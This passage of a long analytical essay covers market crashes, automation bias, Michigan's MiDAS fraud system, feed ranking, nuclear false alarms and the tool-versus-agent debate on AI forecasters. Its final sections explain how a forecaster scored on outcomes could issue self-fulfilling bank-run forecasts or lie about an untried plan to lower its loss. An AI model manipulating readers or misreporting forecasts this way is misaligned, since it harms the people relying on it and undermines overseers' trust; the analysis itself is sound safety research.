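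At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. That was long enough for buyers to return, and futures prices began to recover. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released that September by staff of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the SEC, also describes a second collapse in individual shares. Many firms' systems had shut down automatically when prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the shutdowns removed buyers from the whole market. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), from CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, puts the Dow's largest loss that day at 1,010 points, or about 9%. The index ended the day down 348 points.

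An interruption seems to protect a market when it affects everyone at the same time. Pausing the whole futures market helped in 2010, whereas the breakdown of one link, between futures and shares, made matters worse in 1987.

### Were leverage and regulation to blame instead?

Many economists would say that these episodes had older causes, above all too much borrowing and inattentive regulators. Perrow took a similar view of the much larger financial crisis of 2008. In his 2010 essay *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident*, he argued that executives and politicians had known about the dangers and gone ahead, so his own theory did not explain the crisis.

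Borrowing explains much of the damage in 2007. The simulated losses were modest without it, and a fund with no debt could have waited for prices to recover on Friday. But borrowing alone doesn't explain why so many funds lost money on the same shares in the same three days. Their models had picked similar positions, so they took losses at the same time, and their similar risk rules led them to sell together.

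Borrowing explains much less about 1987. Portfolio insurance moved clients between shares and cash, and it sold more shares as prices fell even for a pension fund with no debt. A better defence of the models is that the crash would have happened anyway. Share prices had reached levels that were hard to justify from past experience. *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988), by the US Congress's investigators at the GAO, attributed the crash to a combination of economic, political, psychological and trading factors. London was already down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though this was partly a delayed reaction because a storm had closed the London market on Friday. The economist Richard Roll later compared the falls across countries and found that differences in how markets were organised explained little.

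The insurers were also a minority of sellers. On Friday 16 October they made 17% of the futures sales by traders other than market makers. But a large sale that others can predict lowers prices by more than its size alone would, because people sell ahead of it and buyers wait. The models probably made the fall faster and deeper, though they probably didn't start it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the 31% they account for.

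In 2010, the investor behind the 75,000 contracts objected that its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. This is a weak defence because the order reached the market within 20 minutes, when buyers were scarce. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who admitted placing large orders that he never meant to fill. He had placed such orders that day, but his part in the crash is disputed.

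Regulation mattered in both cases. The Task Force complained that separate authorities oversaw what had become one market, and it recommended coordinated trading halts, or circuit breakers. These existed by 2010, but Benzinga's *SEC Report* noted that none of the market-wide ones was triggered. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall. Better rules could have limited the damage without any change to the models, though more varied models would also have reduced it. Rules and models are also hard to separate in practice, since investors take on more risk when a model leads them to believe they're protected.

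None of the three crashes destroyed an institution that society depends on. The 1987 crash came closest, because a clearinghouse failure could have stopped people from trading or getting paid.

### What happens when AI models trade

Three papers from 2026 examine whether AI will make such episodes more likely. In the most direct experiment, from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading situations each. They removed the part of each model's orders that responded to the gap between a share's price and its fair value, then compared the remainders. These were more alike in more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. By the formula that applies to the farmers' shared errors, the variance of the average remainder across a large group of models would never fall below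 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. The statistical test compares 21 pairs made from only seven models, so the pairs aren't independent and the result is less certain than it looks.

The researchers then built a market with one share, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer the price stayed to fair value. When all the traders were language models, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude was the more capable model, but Gemini's error was smaller because it placed larger orders when the price was wrong.

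The market became less stable when every model received the same false commentary. In each round, the models received eight messages claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

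This is good evidence that similar traders help when their information is right and do harm when it is wrong, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The harmful condition depended on a message that would have misled any trader who believed it, and the researchers tested that condition on three models, with three runs per setting. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. The markets also had no lenders or forced sales, which caused much of the damage in 2007.

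Meng and Chen study a slower process that could leave funds more exposed. A trading signal is a pattern that helps to predict returns, and it fades as more people trade on it. In their model, the time a signal takes to lose half its value is

*h* = ln 2/(θ + δ)

where θ is the rate at which it would fade anyway and δ is the extra rate due to AI traders who act on similar predictions. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. With 70% of institutions using AI, they calculate a half-life of 18 months, so δ must be about 0.027, more than twice the natural rate. The models also retrain on prices that their own trading has already moved. At those settings, a retrained model would estimate the signal at about 31% of its original strength.

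When a fund's signals weaken, it can give up the strategy or borrow more to keep its returns up. Khandani and Lo found signs of this in the years before 2007. Their simulated strategy earned more than 1% a day before costs in 1995 and less than 0.2% in 2006, so funds had to borrow far more to earn the same return. If AI shortens the life of signals, it may also push funds to borrow more, though Meng and Chen don't test that.

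The paper's evidence is mostly simulated. It reports that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but those portfolios are synthetic, generated to resemble real filings. Its account of the 2010 crash also doesn't match the size of the fall. It estimates an original shock of 3 to 5% and implies that similar algorithms made it 30% larger, or roughly 4 to 6.5%, but the actual fall was 6 to 10%. Even that result depends on counting algorithmic trading in general as AI adoption, although the paper's own definition covers only AI that makes predictions and excludes programs that merely carry out orders, such as the selling algorithm of 2010.

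Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* that the same algorithmic funds can calm markets in good times and destabilise them in bad ones. In their model, the funds help by reading local economic conditions accurately and do harm by making the same errors as each other. Data are harder to read when an economy is far from normal, so the benefit shrinks while the shared errors remain. A degree of similarity between funds that was harmless in a calm year can then destabilise markets, even though the funds haven't changed.

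The researchers looked for this effect in flows of share investment into 19 emerging economies between 2000 and 2024. They tested whether surprises in US interest-rate policy had a larger effect on countries where investors moved with the crowd. They found a large difference in quarters of high stress, when a standard index of expected US share volatility was above 30, but no significant difference in calm quarters. The data therefore support at most half of the theory, because they don't show the funds having a calming effect in good times.

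Even that half is shaky. The effect was not statistically significant in three of the twelve tests, including the one that left out the crisis of 2008–09, and it changed sign when the stress threshold was 35 instead of 30. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect's direction. It defines a positive surprise as looser US policy, and its main coefficient is negative. Read literally, this means that tighter policy draws money into the crowd-following countries during a crisis, but the paper concludes that it drives money out.

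As a stand-in for AI, the study uses how closely changes in a country's cross-border banking positions followed the average of all the countries over two years. For much of the period studied, few of the investors behind those positions can have been using AI. The theoretical point is still useful to supervisors such as the Financial Stability Board, which has proposed indicators for tracking AI in finance. If Toledo and colleagues are right, a level of similarity that looks safe in a quiet year is a poor guide to how the same funds will behave in a crisis. In 1987, portfolio insurers had also looked harmless before the week when they all needed to sell.

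## What changes when a prediction leads to action without a person deciding?

In 1987 a pension fund could refuse its vendor's advice to sell, but in May 2010 an algorithm sold futures without anyone approving each sale. Prices collapsed both times, so a prediction can be dangerous even when a person makes the final decision. The risk added by removing that person depends on how many mistakes they would have caught and how much happens before anyone notices the others.

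### From advice to automatic action

At the dam, the forecast can inform the engineer's decision, set a default that takes effect unless she overrides it, or trigger automatic action that people can at most reverse afterwards. The difference matters most when she does nothing, for example because she is asleep. An early release still costs $1 million and an overflow $20 million. The table gives the average cost when the chance of heavy rain really is 50%, and when it is zero but a faulty gauge makes the model estimate 50%.

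| Arrangement | If the engineer does nothing | Real 50% chance | Faulty gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The gate stays shut | $10 million | Nothing |
| Default | The gate opens after ten minutes | $1 million | $1 million |
| Automatic action | The gate opens at once | $1 million | $1 million |

A system that acts automatically protects the valley even when the engineer is asleep, but it also puts the valley at risk if the gauge is faulty. A system that acts unless she objects within ten minutes is safer than one that acts automatically only if she is awake, spots the fault and objects in time.

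In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores people. A system's official level can differ from how it works in practice. Suppose an engineer hasn't overruled the software in three years. She may be checking carefully and finding that it is nearly always right, or she may have stopped checking. To find out, someone has to record what she does when the software is wrong.

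### How often people correct a wrong prediction

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her.

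*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

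Other experiments have found much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include every case in which the AI was right, so 7% understates how often experts gave way when the AI wrongly contradicted them. If that happened only 100 times, for example, the rate would be 38%. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times, so the AI did slightly more harm than good on this yes-or-no question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found rates of 3.9 to 9.0%, depending on the group, but measured only errors of commission.

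Correct AI advice can help people more than wrong advice harms them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. For students, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6. On those figures, an AI would raise participants' average accuracy if it were right in more than 26% of cases, and students' if it were right in more than 42%. But the average doesn't show which cases go wrong. If a hundred hospitals use the same AI, everyone reading scans there will be more likely to make the same mistake on the same kind of scan.

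People seem to correct more of an AI's mistakes when they know the subject and have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if that took extra work.

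A caseworker with 200 files to close by Friday may behave more like the online workers than the experts, whatever her training. She also encounters fewer errors than the radiologists, who were given wrong suggestions almost a quarter of the time. Someone who encounters one error in a thousand cases will probably be worse at spotting it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system also searched six years of earlier claims, so some cases went back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, the state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the computer's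 conclusions and that large fines were imposed automatically.

By August 2015 the system had made 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000. An initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet reported that this rate applied to findings nobody had reviewed. The agency finished checking all the cases in 2017 and reversed 70% of them, or about 44,000, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Michigan Building Trades reported 85% for the same review.

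These figures suggest that human involvement helped less than one might hope. Before the full review, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false. Suppose those came from the about 22,000 cases that nobody had reviewed. For the overall error rate to reach 70%, more than half of the other 41,000 findings, which someone had presumably looked at, must also have been wrong.

Even a good fraud detector can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency checks a million claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It then flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 49,750 honest ones, so 92% of the accusations are false. The list would still help investigators decide which files to open first, since fraud is about 17 times as common on it as among all claims, but if the agency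 fined everyone on the list, it would penalize people for 49,750 honest claims.

The agency refunded $20.8 million after its review. A 2017 agreement required it to notify people of an accusation and give them time to respond. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit over property it had seized, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The right to respond may be the most valuable of these remedies, because the accused person knows the facts and has a strong incentive to point out a mistake.

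In less than two years, MiDAS accused about one in 200 Michigan residents. At the same rate, a national system would accuse about 1.7 million Americans. Critch and Russell would count harm that widespread as societal, even though each accusation is against one person.

### Feeds that act on predicted clicks

No person could check a social media feed post by post. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms choose content largely by predicting which items will get views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. Suppose a platform awards 1 point for a like and 10 for a comment. A recipe with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A post insulting a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, scores 0.34 and appears first, although nobody at the company chose to promote it.

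There can be billions of these decisions a day. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020. Participants whose feeds were not altered viewed 267 items on a typical day, though they used Facebook more than most users. If the average user viewed only 25 items a day, Facebook still filled almost 6 billion places in US users' feeds each day.

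Critics suspect that ranking by engagement increases affective polarization, meaning hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranking with a chronological feed. Another experiment removed reshared posts, and Nyhan and colleagues cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43% but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social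 Media Algorithms*.

Later teams worked without the platforms' help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed users fewer or more of them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's own algorithm or its chronological feed. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings, each on X, Facebook and Reddit at once. In the table, SD stands for standard deviation.

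| Change to the feed | Participants and duration | Effect on affective polarization | Other political effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | None detected | None detected |
| No reshares, Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | None detected | News knowledge fell by 0.07 SD |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 people, 3 months | None detected | None detected |
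| Fewer hostile posts, X, 2024 | 727 people, 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | – |
| More hostile posts, X, 2024 | 529 people, 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder | – |
| Algorithm switched on, X, 2023 | 1,206 people, 7 weeks | None detected | Views on policy and news 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Algorithm switched off, X, 2023 | 3,759 people, 7 weeks | None detected | None detected |
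| Five alternative rankings, three platforms, 2024–25 | 9,386 people, 6 months | Fell by 0.027 SD | None detected on support for partisan violence, empathy or news knowledge |

The economist Cunningham (2023) warns that failing to detect an effect doesn't mean there is none. The 2020 experiments could have missed an effect on polarization of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. They also changed each participant's feed for only a few weeks, while friends and family kept theirs. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, or up to 0.6 standard deviations. He still doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarization was rising for 20 years before it existed and hasn't risen consistently in other countries. The null results are therefore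 good evidence that changing a person's feed won't quickly reduce polarization, but weaker evidence that social media hasn't slowly increased it.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason why the Meta experiments found so little. X users who switched to the algorithm saw more posts by conservative activists and started to follow some of them. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts. If Facebook users behave the same way, the 2020 experiments turned off the ranking too late to measure its earlier effects. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may have differed in other ways. But the shift in opinion was large enough to matter in a divided country. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't.

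Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X, and Stray and colleagues' rankings raised daily use of X by about 20 seconds while lowering use of Facebook by about as much. A gentler feed might therefore reduce engagement only slightly, but its other effects are harder to predict. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week study of 664 people in which hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, apparently because users felt lonelier. Hiding random posts had no such effect. A platform that introduced this filter for everyone could have harmed millions of people before a survey revealed it.

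### Two false alarms

Nuclear warning systems leave the decision to people, and they have come closer to catastrophe than any content feed. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

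On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and told them it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

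Many people regard this as the best argument for keeping a person in the loop. It shows that one person can stop a false alarm, but one success is little evidence of how often the next officer would do the same. Suppose ten false alarms occur over the years and the officer on duty dismisses each with a probability of 90%. The chance of dismissing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a second officer, who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, also has to be convinced before anyone acts, the chance of stopping all ten rises to about 90%. But if both officers trust the same screen, the second adds very little protection.

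Petrov wasn't the only barrier, because he had no power to launch missiles and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. The officers in 1979 could compare their screens with other instruments, but Petrov had less information because ground radars couldn't yet have seen missiles that far away. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could see the whole mammogram, yet they usually deferred to the suggestion when it was wrong.

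### RYaN, a model that only gave advice

Petrov's superiors already feared an attack. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had announced Operation RYaN, in which Soviet intelligence officers abroad were to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike first. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a worldwide network that monitored these signs, and notes that Soviet estimates of the danger peaked between 1982 and 1984.

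The KGB also fed information into a computer model. According to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. The model was not connected to any weapon and had less autonomy than a spam filter, which moves the messages it flags.

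In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet forces responded with what American analysts called "a high level of Soviet military activity", including new deployments of strike forces. The declassified report concluded that fear of a surprise attack had pushed the Soviets to consider striking first at the earliest sign of American preparations. The officers running the exercise reduced the danger by not responding to the Soviet alert, according to the Archive. If they had put their own forces on alert, RYaN's observers would have had another sign to report.

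That loop resembles the one in predictive policing, where officers find more crime wherever the forecast sends them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so his colleagues abroad reported them without believing them. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2018) support his account of the programme and show that fear of war extended to the Politburo and the General Staff.

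Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Some rank Able Archer just behind the Cuban Missile Crisis, and others consider it much less dramatic. The computer's contribution is also unclear. Andropov's suspicion led him to start the intelligence operation, so the model may mainly have quantified a fear its users already had. Even if that is all it did, RYaN is a strong reason to doubt that a system must be autonomous to be dangerous. A forecast can be dangerous without controlling any missiles if the people who do control them believe it and have no independent way to check it.

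### Time to intervene and the chance to undo

A system can act without a person deciding, act too fast to stop, or do something nobody can undo. These are separate properties, and the cases combine them in different ways, but people often use "autonomous" to mean the second or third.

| System | Who decides | Time to intervene | Can people undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Mostly software | Months | Partly, with refunds that came years later |
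| Feed ranking | Software | Almost none for one post, years for the formula | Partly, because users keep following the accounts they found |
| Missile warning | People | Minutes | Not once the missiles have left |
| RYaN | People | Months | Yes for an alert, no for an attack |

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting and confirming it uses up much of that time. A leader with five minutes left to judge a warning is formally in charge but depends almost entirely on what the screen shows. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a mild version of the same problem. Time pressure didn't make the experts in the study follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

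With enough time, people can supervise an automatic system without deciding each case. The number of wrong actions it takes before anyone stops it is

wrong actions = actions per month × share that are wrong × months until someone notices

MiDAS produced about 2,850 findings a month for 22 months, and 70% of them were wrong, which amounts to about 2,000 false accusations a month. If staff had checked 20 random findings at the end of the first month, about 14 would probably have been wrong. The check would have taken a few days, and stopping the system then would have prevented roughly 42,000 false accusations.

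This kind of audit works because one false accusation doesn't ruin a state and the agency can withdraw it. It doesn't work for a missile launch, because there may be no chance to correct the first mistake. The only remedy there is to gain time before the decision. Nuclear powers do this partly by keeping missiles on submarines, because a leader who knows those missiles would survive an attack can wait to see whether the warning is real.

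## Can a system that only predicts come to act like an agent?

RYaN frightened Soviet leaders, but nothing in the program favoured one outcome over another. An agent, by contrast, chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. An agent that published forecasts could issue an alarming one because of how readers would react. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether a system built only to predict could come to behave like this. The answer seems to depend less on the system's accuracy than on how its developers score it and whether some process compares possible answers before the system gives one.

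### Tools and oracles

Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building tools instead of agents. He was criticising the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for assuming that very capable AI would have goals. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore the suggestion, and the program gains nothing by tricking her.

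In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and the alternatives. Programmers can usually write the calculation separately from the step that acts, so they can leave that step out. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. An agent might carry out the first, but a person reading the list would reject it.

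Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that displaying the plan is harder than it sounds. People can easily understand a route on a map, but if an AI proposes a DNA sequence whose protein should cure cancer, they may have no way to check the claim. Programmers might then tell the system to prefer answers that users understand, or that leave users better off, and it would choose its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

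This warning about scoring is fair, but it describes a system whose score depends on what the patient does, and Google Maps needn't have such a score. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* described the difficulty more precisely, noting that a program that predicts the result of an action could be predicting what happens if people carry it out, or what happens if the program recommends it. A prediction about the recommendation includes how people react to it, and a program that compares recommendations on that basis is choosing its outputs for their effects.

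Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles, AIs that only answer questions, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, and they reviewed ways of controlling one. Karnofsky objected that they treated the oracle as an agent trapped in a box, whereas he saw no reason for a tool to have any goals to contain. Bostrom later suggested that an oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict. Both worries assume that the system has the goal of improving its score, which is the point in dispute.

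### Why people may turn tools into agents

Even if tools can remain tools, their owners may prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools in both speed and intelligence. If a person's checks account for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed while keeping those checks. Customers also want results more than advice. A driver who uses directions to reach a place would be better served by a car that drove her there.

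The less familiar argument is that acting can make a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to spend on a hard question. In a medical trial, researchers can learn more from the same number of patients if, as results come in, they assign more of them to the treatments whose effects are still uncertain. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

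This is mainly a prediction about what people will build, and it has held up well for general-purpose AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) count coding agents among the systems that already make mistakes faster than people can check for them. The prediction applies less well to many narrow predictors. A rain model would improve if it could request extra balloon readings over a developing storm, but that ability would not let it gain from what the public does. Choosing data is a much more limited kind of agency than choosing forecasts for their effect on readers.

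Karnofsky had anticipated the point about competition, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release a powerful agent to get ahead of rivals would probably also ignore any theory of how to make it safe, so the remedy was security against such people. This doesn't refute Branwen, but it shows that someone deliberately turning a predictor into an agent is a separate danger from training doing so unintentionally.

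### A bank with three correct forecasts

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about the unintended case in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about a company whose machine predicts whatever its customers ask. The staff argue about whether a machine trained only to reduce its errors would start making self-fulfilling prophecies, and a small calculation shows how it could.

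Suppose a trusted service publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 2%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. If it announces 50%, just enough of them withdraw to make the chance 50%. All three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning each is correct once people have reacted to it.

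The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so when the forecast *p* is also the true chance, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The table also gives the expected loss under another common measure, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred.

| Forecast, and chance of failure once published | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
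|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A system that searches for the lowest expected loss will announce 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail because of it. Compared with the calm forecast of 2%, this lowers the expected Brier loss by about 0.01 and raises the chance of failure by 97 percentage points. The score does not favour bank failures, though. If the calm forecast had been 0.5%, its expected loss would have been 0.005 and the same search would have chosen it.

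Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this problem applies to every score that rewards honesty about events the forecaster can't affect. Once the forecaster can affect those events, the score rewards making them more predictable, as with the exaggerated loan forecast. In the worst case, this threatens human life, because a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

### What the bank forecaster needs

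The system can arrive at 99% in this way only if three conditions hold. Its score must depend on what happens after publication. Something must compare the possible answers by their expected scores. The system must also model its own influence well enough to predict how readers would react to each answer. The table shows whether two ordinary kinds of model meet these conditions.

| Condition | AI weather model | Model of bank failures or prices |
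|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes after publication | Not in any way that matters, because the weather ignores forecasts | Often, once a firm retrains it on recent data |
| Search over possible answers | No, it computes each scenario directly | Rarely inside the model, but firms compare versions in live use |
| Knowledge of its own influence | No, none of its variables describes readers | Sometimes, because large traders estimate how far their own orders move prices |

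The weather model meets none of these conditions, and making it more accurate wouldn't change that. It could still contribute to thousands of deaths by failing to predict a storm, but it can't do so on purpose.

A market model comes closer to being an agent. If it only estimates the chance of default from old records, it meets none of the conditions either. Retraining on new records can lead it to one of the self-consistent forecasts, but which one it reaches depends on its starting point, not on which has the lowest loss. A trading program that picks orders for their expected profit, including their effect on the price, meets all three conditions, with profit in place of accuracy. It is already an agent in the sense used here, although its options may be limited to buying and selling.

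### Selection can do the searching

The search can also take place outside the model. Suppose a company runs three versions of its bank forecaster in three similar countries, one that tends to announce 2%, one 50% and one 99%, and keeps the version with the lowest average loss. None of the versions compares answers or represents its readers, but the company ends up with the 99% version, which causes runs. The company would need about 1,200 banks per country before the gap in average loss between the 2% and 99% versions reached twice its standard error, and people would notice the bank failures well before then. A platform that tests feeds can collect that many clicks in seconds, with no visible failures to alert anyone. Christiano worried about this kind of selection in automated A/B tests.

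David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested the idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a paper on learners that change their own future data. In one test, a simulated learner could accept a smaller reward now to get a better situation at the next step. The researchers had set it to count only the immediate reward, so it should have ignored the future. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and repeatedly copies the more successful ones. Some learners began to accept the smaller reward, because those that did scored better over the longer periods on which the outer loop compared them.

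The researchers also simulated a service that recommends content by predicting clicks. With a strong enough outer loop, the recommenders improved their results partly by changing which users they had and what those users liked. In the simpler test, the behaviour stopped when the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one inherited conditions created by others. The results show that inspecting the inner training rule isn't enough to rule out the incentive, because a developer can add it later by choosing among finished models. These were toy environments built to expose the incentive, so the results don't measure how often real systems respond to it.

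Hudson lists other routes to agent-like behavior. A model might learn to search internally without being programmed to. Or a model trained only on historical data might learn that accurate forecasts are the goal, then pursue that goal in a setting where it represents its forecasts as affecting the outcome. Both routes require a model that represents itself and its readers, which is plausible for a very capable general system but hard to imagine in a model that only forecasts rain.

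### Taking away the reason to manipulate

One remedy is to ask the system only what would happen if nobody read its answer. The system then can't exploit the forecast's influence on events. Suppose a bank would have a 5% chance of failing if no forecast appeared, and that publishing 5% reassures some depositors and lowers the chance to 3%. The forecast is then two points too high, which does little harm. But if the chance without a forecast were 60%, publishing that figure could start a run. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer, so the forecast doesn't describe the actual world. He is right that this makes the forecast less accurate, but a system that causes a run by accident is still less worrying than one that searches for ways to cause one.

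Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each thing the user might do, but the forecaster can then lower its expected loss by lying. Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In terms of the bank, suppose a regulator can choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of saving the bank, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. If the forecaster tells the truth, the regulator chooses A and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the regulator chooses B, which is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The forecaster isn't penalized for lying about A, because nobody ever tries A.

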